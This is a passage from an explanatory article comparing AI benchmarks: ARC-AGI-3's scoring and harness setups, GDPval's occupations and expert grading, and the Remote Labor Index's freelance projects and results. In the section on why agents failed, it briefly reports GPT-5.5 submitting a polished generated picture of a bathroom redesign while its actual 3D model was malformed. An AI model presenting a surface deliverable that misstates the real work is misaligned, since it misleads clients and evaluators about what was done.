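so taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and taking ten times as many would earn 1%. A cap limits the reward for unusually short solutions. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, they carry weights of 1 to 5, so the last accounts for a third of the total. The foundation averages the results over all games, and stops a system that has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

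These rules make low scores hard to interpret. A system that completed only the first level of every five-level game, taking five times as many actions as the baseline, would score 0.04 × 1/15, or about 0.3%. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, which is very poor but doesn't mean that it solved one level in 200.

### Two setups and two sets of scores

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
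|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79–81% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Reports differ slightly on Fable 5.2's standard score. Zvi Mowshowitz gave 79% in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* in November, while Faisal gives 81.2% from the results ARC Prize published in December. ARC Prize lists a score of 97.7% for the model without naming the setup, but that is far too high to be a standard score.

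The setups differ mainly in how much earlier information they keep available to the model. In both, software called a scaffold or harness gives the model the state of the game and sends back its moves. The standard harness treats every company's model the same and carries forward only the notes the model writes in its visible replies. OpenAI found that this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The model still had a record of recent moves, but without the reasoning behind them.

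The adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the private reasoning and summarizes old material instead of deleting it. When OpenAI tried these two settings with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated about a sixth as much text. For GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered more than how long the model thought before each move. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with reasoning set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard setup with reasoning set to its maximum.

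ARC Prize kept the software minimal because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of engineers who had studied the games. Researchers at Duke University built a harness for three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on others. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% in another game. In July 2026, when the best official score was far lower, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported a near-perfect score in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They tested only the easier public games, reran those with low scores using a stronger model, and kept the better result.

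The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, after OpenAI's complaint, Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, though it partly measures how well a model takes notes. The adapted score shows how well a model learns new games when it works as its developer intended. It is the fairer score for judging whether AI can match people at learning something new, because the people at the test centre remembered their earlier thoughts. Comparisons over time are misleading if they mix the two scores. Many reports, including TNW's launch coverage by its own admission, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6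 Sol's 7.8%, but Astra's comparable score is 62.7%.

### What a low score showed

AI models can be useful even when they score low on ARC-AGI-3. When the benchmark appeared, every leading model scored under 1%, but programmers were already using AI models for real work. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, later scored 7.8%, and by then it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

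The foundation plausibly explains the mismatch by arguing that reasoning models do well in fields where they have plenty of background knowledge and where answers can be checked exactly during training. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions. A new game with a hidden goal offers no background knowledge to draw on. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly notes that a system can outperform an educated adult on tasks that depend on knowledge and still score near zero on ARC. It warns that a definition of AGI tied to these puzzles may measure aptitude for the puzzles.

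The setup only partly explained the low scores. Even with its memory intact, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, below OpenAI's own estimate of 48% for the average tester. The model could prove new theorems but was still worse than ordinary people at learning a simple game. This was a real gap in its general competence that tests of office work or mathematics would probably have missed. The gap closed quickly, with the best standard score rising from 0.5% to 62.7% within six months of the launch.

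### What a near-perfect score shows

A score near 100% is good evidence that a system can learn this kind of game from very little play. ARC Prize found that, in the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize deliberately made the non-public games different from the public ones, so memorized solutions are unlikely to explain the result.

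But counting actions captures only part of Chollet's definition, because it ignores the time a model spends thinking between moves and everything it learned in training. A model trained on thousands of similar invented games would look just as efficient as one that had never seen such a game, if both took the same number of actions. The only safeguard is that the test games are new, and the grid puzzles showed how that safeguard can weaken. Computation is also expensive. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while human testers cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

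Specially prepared systems can now also do well with much less hardware. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public competition leaderboard while running an openly available model on a single graphics processor with no internet access. The score came from many separate design and training choices. It is evidence of what such a system can do at ARC, but much weaker evidence of the underlying model's general competence.

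ARC Prize said at the launch that a saturated benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated the point after Astra's result. It called the result meaningful progress towards generalization, but noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not reflect the "complexity and open-endedness of the real world". Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agreed that the result was impressive, said the key unknown was how robust the ability is, and expected the model to have many problems with open-ended work.

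Scores within the ARC series give a reason to doubt that this ability transfers easily. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In November a smaller model from Thinking Machines, Inkling 2 Small, scored 81.7% and 2.55%. The games in ARC-AGI-3 require exploration and memory in addition to the skills needed for ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles, and the standard setup may have held some models back. Still, both tests are meant to measure how well a system learns something new, and these two models' high scores on the first did not carry over to the second.

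ARC scores can also differ from broader measures. TNW reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's combined index, the same as the model it replaced, despite its huge gain on ARC-AGI-3. Rankings based on human preferences can differ from ARC's too. In mid-2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led the text ranking on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. On ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize listed a preview of that model at 3.8%, behind Claude Opus 4 at 8.6% and the cheaper o4-mini at 6.1%. The gap between Gemini and Opus was about six puzzles out of 120, so the ARC order was uncertain. But there is little reason to expect the two rankings to match, since voters reward knowledge and a pleasant style, neither of which helps with a grid puzzle.

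The foundation chooses tasks for each version that are easy for people but hard for current AI. The first scores on a new version are therefore bound to be low and, as with Humanity's Last Exam, don't show how well AI does on tasks in general. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, which will target the ability to invent new ideas, in early 2027.

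## GDPval: comparing AI with professionals on office work

GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in September 2025, compares files made by AI models with those made by experienced professionals for the same request. The name comes from gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. Unlike ARC's puzzles, GDPval's tasks come from paid work, such as writing legal briefs and building financial spreadsheets. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenAI chose the occupations, collected the tasks and graded the results.

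### From GDP to 44 occupations

OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. They ranged from real estate (13.8%) and government (11.3%) down to information (5.4%), and together made up about 76% of GDP.

Within each sector, OpenAI ranked occupations by the total wages their workers earn and kept the top five that counted as mainly digital. Total wages depend on the number of workers as well as their pay, so these are not simply the best-paid jobs. Retail has only four occupations on the list, so there are 44 in total instead of 45. Together, workers in these 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year.

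Each occupation has 30 tasks in the full set of 1,320 and five in the public "gold" subset of 220. General and operations managers, who together earn $477 billion a year, count as much as concierges, who together earn $1.8 billion. The five real estate occupations account for about 2% of the wages but 11% of the tasks. A GDPval score is an average over occupations, and weighting it by wages could change it noticeably. That would be hard to do well with the public subset, because the five tasks for general managers would determine 16% of the score.

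### The 60% rule

To decide which occupations were digital, OpenAI used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. OpenAI had its GPT-4o model label each task as digital or not, and counted an occupation as digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total after weighting.

The weights come from O\*NET's ratings of how frequent, important and relevant each task is. OpenAI divided each rating by its maximum and averaged the three:

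task score = (frequency / 7 + importance / 5 + relevance / 100) / 3

A task's weight is its score divided by the sum of the scores for the occupation. Take an invented occupation, gallery manager, with five tasks:

| Task | Frequency | Importance | Relevance | Score | Weight | Digital? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer emails from artists | 7.0 | 4.0 | 90 | 0.9 | 23.7% | Yes |
| Keep the accounts | 4.2 | 4.5 | 90 | 0.8 | 21.1% | Yes |
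| Write the catalogue | 3.5 | 4.0 | 80 | 0.7 | 18.4% | Yes |
| Hang and light the works | 2.1 | 5.0 | 80 | 0.7 | 18.4% | No |
| Unpack and inspect deliveries | 2.8 | 4.5 | 80 | 0.7 | 18.4% | No |

The digital tasks add up to 63%, so the occupation qualifies. If gallery managers hung works and unpacked deliveries as often as they answered emails, the digital share would fall to 57% and the whole occupation would be excluded, including digital tasks such as emails and accounts.

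The 60% is not a share of working hours, because the ratings cover how often people do a task but not how long it takes. A gallery manager might spend two full days hanging an exhibition and ten minutes a day on email, yet email would have the larger weight.

### How GDPval covers a nurse's job

Once an occupation qualifies, GDPval includes only its computer work. Reviewers used OpenAI models to check, among other things, that each proposed task was mainly done on a computer. The gallery manager's physical tasks, 37% of the job by weight, would be left out. A system that matched professionals on 85% of the digital tasks would have matched them on about 54% of the whole job.

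Registered nurses earn $323 billion a year in total, more than any other GDPval occupation except general managers. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives a nursing care plan as an example of the work products behind the tasks. A model can write that plan without being able to insert a drip, turn a patient over in bed or notice that someone has gone pale. GDPval therefore samples a nurse's paperwork, and a high score in that occupation is not evidence that a model can provide hands-on care.

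Nursing passed the 60% digital threshold, although Dingel and Neiman had classified it as impossible to do from home. The wording of the labels may explain this. The paper calls the two groups of tasks digital and non-digital, but OpenAI's announcement describes the first group as tasks without physical work or manual labour. Calming a frightened patient is neither manual labour nor a digital task. A looser label would also help to explain how recreation workers and police supervisors made the list.

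Audio and video technicians also do both paperwork and physical work. One of their public GDPval tasks, which Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces, is to draw a one-page stage plan for a five-member touring band. The plan must show every amplifier, microphone and loudspeaker, with numbered lists of the sound inputs and outputs. The task doesn't include carrying in the equipment or connecting it.

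### Writing the tasks and comparing the work

OpenAI recruited professionals with at least four years' experience (14 on average), accepting about a tenth of applicants. The professionals wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product that the professional made in response. Other experts reviewed each task at least three times, and five on average. The professionals estimated that the gold tasks take between half an hour and 100 hours, with a median of five hours.

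Reviewers rated the gold tasks 4.5 out of 5 on average for how well they represented the occupation. That is better evidence than most benchmarks offer, but the tasks weren't randomly sampled. The professionals chose what to submit, and the screening models flagged tasks that looked too simple, such as five-minute jobs. The gold tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 tasks that O\*NET lists (14%) and 26 of its 41 broader work activities.

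To grade a model, OpenAI showed experts in the task's occupation the request, the reference files and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by the model and one by the professional. The experts chose the better one or called a tie, taking more than an hour per comparison on average. Each model attempted each gold task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model.

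The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The main result is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders judged the model's work as good as or better than the professional's. Counting ties makes a large difference. A model that wins 30% of comparisons and ties 40% has a win rate of 30% but a win-or-tie rate of 70%. Epoch AI shows the win rate by default on its GDPval page, so its numbers can look much lower than OpenAI's for the same model.

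| Date | Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | about 74% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

The April figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. The best score rose by 37 percentage points in about seven months.

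In the 2025 tests, models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their results declined steadily as tasks got longer. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for how its documents and slides looked, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions. The Decoder (2025) notes that Opus 4.1 had a fairly high overall rate even though it was far behind people on plain-text tasks. Graders were meant to consider style and layout, which clients care about, but readers can't tell from a single rate whether a model won because its figures were right or because its slides looked better.

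Some of the early failures were easy to fix. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt telling the model to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. The black squares disappeared, and the model's win rate rose by five points. Helping a model show its full ability in a test is called *elicitation*, and a GDPval score partly reflects how carefully the testers did it.

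Training may account for part of the later rise too. OpenAI trained an experimental version of GPT-5 further to see whether its GDPval results would improve, and they did. The requests and reference files for the gold tasks have been public since 2025, so other developers can train models on them. OpenAI did not publish the professionals' finished work with the tasks, so simple memorization is a less likely explanation for higher scores here than on exam questions.

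### Why 85% is not the share of a job AI can do

A win-or-tie rate describes separate pieces of work that OpenAI selected and that an expert compared afterwards. An employer would first have to find out which pieces were good enough, and that takes time. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the average time per task when a professional tries the model once, checks the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

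expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Here *M* is the model's working time, *R* is the time needed to review its work, *w* is the share of results that are good enough, and *H* is the time the professional needs to do the task alone. On the gold tasks, *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* averaged 109.

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, roughly 90 times as fast as a professional. With *w* at 39%, the formula gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 11% less than the 404 minutes a professional takes alone. For GPT-4o, with *w* at 12.5%, the total is 464 minutes, so professionals would have worked faster without it.

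If *w* were 84.9%, GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate, and the other times stayed as they were for GPT-5, the professional would spend about 175 minutes on an average task. That would be a saving of 57%, which is large but well short of 85%.

The formula probably overstates the extra time needed to review AI work, because managers also check people's work and the formula doesn't count that time. It also understates the harm from errors, because it treats a dangerous mistake like any other result that has to be redone.

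Work that loses a comparison can still be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate work by GPT-5 that had lost. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including 3% that were "catastrophic", the label for things like a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. About half were "acceptable but subpar", and in the other 23% the experts judged the model's work better than the professional's. A win shows only that the model's work was better than one professional's attempt, which may itself have been poor.

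Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the paper presents the rate as a measure of automation. In the announcement, OpenAI points out that a job usually involves more than a list of tasks someone could write down. In a revised version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues warn that people could misuse the results to make premature claims about job replacement.

### How far the graders agree

To measure agreement, OpenAI scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a win and a tie have an agreement of 0.5. Agreement between experts averaged 71%.

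Agreement of 71% is modest, since two graders picking winners by coin toss would agree 50% of the time. Agreement was higher for weak models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's. The strongest models, whose ranking attracts the most interest, are therefore the hardest to grade.

Random disagreement affects a score less when there are many comparisons. If all 1,980 were independent, a score of 85% would have a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way. But the nine comparisons on each task share one request and one professional's work. In the worst case, the nine provide no more information than one would, and the margin is about 4.7 points.

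If OpenAI graded the 2026 models in the same way, GPT-5.5's 1.9-point lead over GPT-5.4 could easily be noise. So could the slightly lower score of GPT-5.5 Pro, the premium version of the same model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's deficit of almost 18 points is far too large to be noise.

More comparisons would not remove a bias that graders share, such as a liking for polished slides.

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so OpenAI also built an automatic grader from GPT-5. It agreed with experts 66% of the time, five points less than experts agreed with each other. Chance agreement is 50%, so the grader's margin over chance was about a quarter smaller than the experts'. It also agreed with experts less often when it judged OpenAI's own strong models, which fits earlier findings that models tend to favour their own output. OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for experts.

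### Artificial Analysis's version

Most GDPval scores for the newest models come from a version without human graders. Artificial Analysis runs models on the 220 gold tasks and gives them web search, a place to run code and up to 250 turns per task. An AI judge then compares the work of two models without knowing which model produced which, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis picks GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5 as the judge for each comparison.

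The results are Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn wins and losses into points. On the usual scale, a player rated 100 points above their opponent should win about 64% of the time. Artificial Analysis fixed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 points and rated the other models relative to it.

Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the order of these three is uncertain. Claude Fable 5.2, which tops HLE-Diamond, is sixth with 1830. No OpenAI model is in the top 15. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra used 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 60 for Claude Opus 5, so OpenAI's recent models may do less work on each document.

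Using a panel of three judges reduces the risk that one judge's bias towards models from its own family decides the ranking. Muse and Kimi also scored well without a model from either of their families on the panel, which suggests that this bias isn't the main cause of the ranking.

However, this version drops the comparison with professionals that made GDPval informative about human work. A model rated 1866 usually beats one rated 1600, but the ratings don't show whether either model is as good as a person. Patwardhan and colleagues had suggested replacing the human baseline with stronger models so that the test would never reach a ceiling, and doing so does keep the leading models distinguishable.

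Artificial Analysis removed its GDPval scores from its combined index in version 5.0. The largest part of the index's office-work category is now a test built around multi-week projects, in which models must work from thousands of source files.

### Shorter prompts and missing parts of office work

GDPval's prompts contain all the information needed for the task, and Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much that helps. They shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Experts then graded the work GPT-5 produced from the shortened prompts.

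GPT-5 did worse with the short prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The size of the drop can't be compared with the headline results, because the experiment used an earlier version of the gold tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues also don't report giving the short prompts to professionals, who might have done worse too. So the experiment shows that GPT-5 depended on detailed instructions, but not that it depended on them more than a person would.

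Graders rated 89% of the original prompts as well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as real instructions, and fewer than 3% as overspecified. The difficulty that GDPval leaves out mostly comes before anyone writes an instruction. In OpenAI's example, a lawyer may have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is needed.

OpenAI lists several other kinds of work that GDPval leaves out:

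- physical tasks and manual labour
- tasks that need a lot of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have but rarely write down
- work with proprietary software or with information that identifies real people
- communication between people

The tasks are also one-shot, so the model gets no feedback on a draft, whereas a professional can ask what a client meant, show a first version and revise it.

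These exclusions affect some occupations much more than others. An editor may spend most of the day on text that a model could receive as a file. But GDPval also covers sales managers, social workers and customer service representatives, who do much of their work by talking to people. It can test whether a model writes a good sales report, but not whether it can tell that a customer is about to back out. Because every occupation counts equally in the average, a high overall score doesn't show how little of some jobs the tasks represent.

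### OpenAI's case for testing before adoption

Economists can study AI's effects by tracking how many companies use it or how much it adds to GDP, which Patwardhan and colleagues call lagging indicators. Electricity, aircraft and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because companies had to change how they worked and governments had to change their rules. OpenAI adds that the internet and smartphones took more than a decade to go from invention to widespread use. A direct test of what models can do gives evidence much sooner.

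In September 2025, the best model tested on GDPval already matched or beat professionals in almost half of the comparisons. GDP figures could not have shown this, which is a good argument for running such tests. A competitor's model came first in the results OpenAI published, so the test was not obviously biased towards OpenAI's own products.

Whether a high score predicts adoption depends on why adoption is slow. If companies are just slow to buy software and retrain staff, the score is an early sign of later effects. But companies may also hold back because models fail at things GDPval leaves out, such as finding the right context, using in-house software and dealing with clients. In that case, scores could approach 100% while people still did much of the work. The GDPval results don't show which explanation is right, because every task comes with its context supplied and needs no one else's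 cooperation.

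## The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) measures how often AI agents (models that work through many steps with software tools) complete freelance projects at least as well as a professional did. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released it in October 2025. Most RLI projects are jobs that clients had already paid for, whereas experts wrote GDPval's tasks for that benchmark. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) reports that the projects took professionals a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. The 240 projects total more than 6,000 hours of work worth $143,991.

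### Choosing the projects

The projects come mainly from Upwork, a freelance marketplace that sorts work into 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues excluded categories that require physical labour, a team or conversation with a client. They also excluded work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that evaluators can't view in a web browser, such as desktop software.

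RLI also excludes content writing and related categories, in this case because AI could already do many of those projects. This makes RLI harder for AI than freelance work in general. AI would probably do better on a random sample of Upwork jobs, which would include articles and advertising copy.

The researchers then paid 358 freelancers about $41 per project for samples of past work, which produced 550 projects. The freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork. 240 projects in 23 categories remained after several rounds of checks for missing files, private information and unusable formats. About 30 of those came from creators whose work the researchers had found online, and a few were custom commissions.

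Mazeika and colleagues call the index highly representative of remote knowledge work. The evidence is good for project length, since the average matches that of 275 jobs by a random sample of Upwork freelancers. It is weaker for the kind of work, because they estimated Upwork's mix of work from its category names, so a category with few jobs counted as much as one with many. They acknowledge that the actual jobs on Upwork lean more towards software.

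The median project cost $200 and the most expensive cost $22,500, about 16% of the total value of all the projects. RLI's main score, the automation rate, counts every project equally, regardless of price. Manus, the best agent at launch, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the total value, because the six projects it completed were cheaper than average.

### The earbud project, from brief to verdict

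Each project includes a brief, input files and the professional's finished work. The agent gets only the brief and the input files.

One of the ten public projects is for a company with a new earbud design. The job is to make five short marketing animations, plus 3D models of the earbuds and their case. The animations must show the silicone tips, the left and right markings, the charging case, and a stem that detaches so the user can replace the battery. The input folder contains five images: the earbuds from the front, back and top, the replaceable battery, and the case. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on the project.

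An agent has to work out the earbuds' 3D shape from flat pictures, build it, animate it and export everything in the right formats. All five clips must show the same earbuds, and the 3D models must match them. A video generator might produce one attractive clip, but it wouldn't supply the 3D models, and the earbuds might change shape between clips.

Human evaluators then open the agent's files and the freelancer's files in a web viewer and give the agent's work one of three grades:

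1. It doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the professional's work, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for grade 2 and is better overall than the professional's work.

Three people grade each project independently and the majority decides. Grades 2 and 3 count as successes. GPT-5's earbuds failed.

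Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. So they ask evaluators for an overall judgement instead. If the professional's work has small flaws, evaluators must forgive similar flaws in the agent's.

Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but almost every project failed, and two people who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They re-examined every success and also checked 50 randomly chosen projects, finding none that evaluators had wrongly failed. Still, a sample of 50 can't rule out an error rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the top score at launch.

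Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each project, while GDPval's evaluators spent more than an hour on each comparison. The shorter time was enough when most of the work had glaring faults, and evaluators were instructed to stop as soon as they found a fatal one. Better work takes longer to judge, and Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to agree less often as agents improve.

### From six projects to ninety-nine

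| Date | System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

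Fable 5's score was first reported as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that evaluators had tested the model on only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to it. The current figure of 15.8% comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

The November scores come from comparisons that Anthropic published with Fable 5.2. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports them and warns that 41.3% is not the share of the world's jobs that AI will eliminate.

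Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no margins of error for the automation rate. If the 240 projects were a random sample, the margin would be about ±4.6 percentage points for Fable 5 and ±6.2 for Fable 5.2. The rise between the two is much too large to be noise, but the ranking at launch meant little because the six agents had each completed only two to six projects.

### Why agents failed

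Mazeika and colleagues categorized the faults that evaluators described in about 400 evaluations from the index's launch. Of the agents' submissions, 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% had missing or unfinished parts, 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files, and 14.8% had inconsistencies between files. A submission could have several of these faults. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the brief asked for 8 minutes. Others drew with childish geometric shapes or designed a house that looked different from one view to the next.

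Many of these mistakes would be obvious to anyone who looked at the finished work, but agents often couldn't check it, especially in architecture, games and web development. The early successes were mostly in sound effects, audio editing, logos, advertisements, written reports and interactive charts.

By July 2026 the faults had become less crude. One project was to make a new version of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were simple rounded shapes that a professional would not deliver. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures.

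An evaluator has to open the 3D model to notice that the bathroom picture is fake, which helps explain why automatic grading failed. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it so that its scores for four earlier systems matched the human average of 3.3%. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while human evaluators scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. An AI judge can help track which systems are improving, but RLI needs people to determine how many projects a client would accept.

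### Three tests of valuable work, three very different scores

In February 2026 the best scores on three tests of economically valuable digital work were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on RLI. APEX-Agents comes from the company Mercor and has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Brand and Burnham (2026) compared the three tests for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

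| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | RLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Usual output | Text and office files | Text | Video, images, audio, 3D models |
| Source of tasks | Written by experts | Written by experts, then made harder for AI | Past freelance jobs |
| Irrelevant files | None | Many | None |
| Grading | Experts compare with a professional's work | AI checks a list of facts | Experts compare with a professional's work |

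Task length does not seem to explain RLI's low score well, although Brand and Burnham partly attribute the score to it. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but a much lower score than GDPval. When the Center for AI Safety later grouped RLI projects by how long they had taken professionals, the July models did no worse on the long ones, and possibly slightly better. The models still could not transcribe music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. On GDPval, however, models did worse as tasks got longer, so length may matter more when the tasks are otherwise similar.

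The kind of output probably accounts for more of the gap. GDPval and APEX-Agents mostly require text, spreadsheets and slides, which language models are good at producing. RLI contains more video, design and 3D work, partly because Mazeika and colleagues excluded most writing. Multimedia work varies in difficulty for AI. Logos and sound effects were among the first successes, while the hardest projects seem to be those in which an agent has to operate design software, look at the result and correct it, as with the earbuds.

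The source of the tasks also affects the scores, though a real job isn't necessarily harder than an invented one. Choosing tasks that AI does badly lowers a score. Mercor's reviewers used language models to make tasks harder, and RLI left out categories that AI already handled well. GDPval's screening was milder and mostly flagged tasks that looked too simple. Some of the difference between the three scores therefore comes from decisions about which tasks to keep.

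Clutter could help explain why APEX-Agents scores were lower than GDPval scores, but not why RLI scores were lowest. In one APEX-Agents task, a model must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law. The relevant documents sit among files about another client and privacy laws from outside Europe. Each RLI folder contains only what the project needs. Brand and Burnham consider that fairly realistic for freelancers, who usually know little about a client's wider business, but less realistic for office workers.

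The grading rule can't explain much of the gap between GDPval and RLI, because both count work that is at least as good as a professional's. Ties contributed only 14 percentage points to GDPval's 74%, so counting only wins would still have given 60%. In APEX-Agents, an AI model instead checks each answer against a list of specific facts. This is more reliable than asking it to judge a 3D animation, but it doesn't show whether a client would be happy with the whole document.

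Brand and Burnham compared existing tests that differ in many ways at once, so they can rule out some explanations for the gap but can't measure how much each of the others contributes. To measure that, researchers would have to change one feature at a time, for instance by adding irrelevant files to GDPval tasks.

The gap persists in models newer than February's. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 73.5% on APEX-Agents, but the model scored 21.3% on RLI. Mercor's score uses a revised set of tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with February's 30%. Still, the two scores give very different impressions of how much professional work Opus 5.5 can do.

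### When a low score reflects the setup

In RLI's first tests, agents worked in a poor environment. By default, those that used a virtual desktop had one hour per project, while the median project had taken a professional more than eleven hours. Little of the relevant software was installed. The desktop ran Linux, which doesn't support Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so agents had to use less capable alternatives. A freelancer under the same conditions would probably have failed most of the projects too.

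Other agents worked through a command line and had access to separate image, speech and video generators. Brand and Burnham point out that this scaffold strongly encouraged agents to use those tools, so their videos had the video generator's weaknesses, such as garbled lettering. The choice of scaffold may have affected the score. GPT-5 completed four projects through the command line and two with the virtual desktop, although a difference of two projects could be chance.

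Money was less of a constraint. Each agent could spend up to $30 on a project, but the average was $2.34.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI then installed more software and allowed much more time. Claude Opus 4.5, tested after these changes, still scored only 3.75%, or nine projects. Brand and Burnham are probably right that the first evaluations understated what models could do, but the Opus 4.5 result suggests that the one-hour limit and missing software were not the main reason for scores near zero.

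The July tests used a more extensive setup, in which agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, when needed, a powerful graphics processor. They worked in Claude Code or Codex CLI, coding tools that Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers already use, with the added ability to take screenshots and click. A second agent acted as a demanding client by opening the files, criticizing the work and sending it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found that this loop improved results but didn't report by how much.

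Both the models and the setup changed between February and July, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the rise from 4.2% to 15.8%. Running an older model such as Opus 4.5 in the July setup would help separate the two effects. Comparing models within July is fairer. Fable 5 completed 38 projects and Opus 4.8 completed 20 in the same kind of scaffold, so most of that difference probably comes from the models. However, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50, because it costs more per unit of text.

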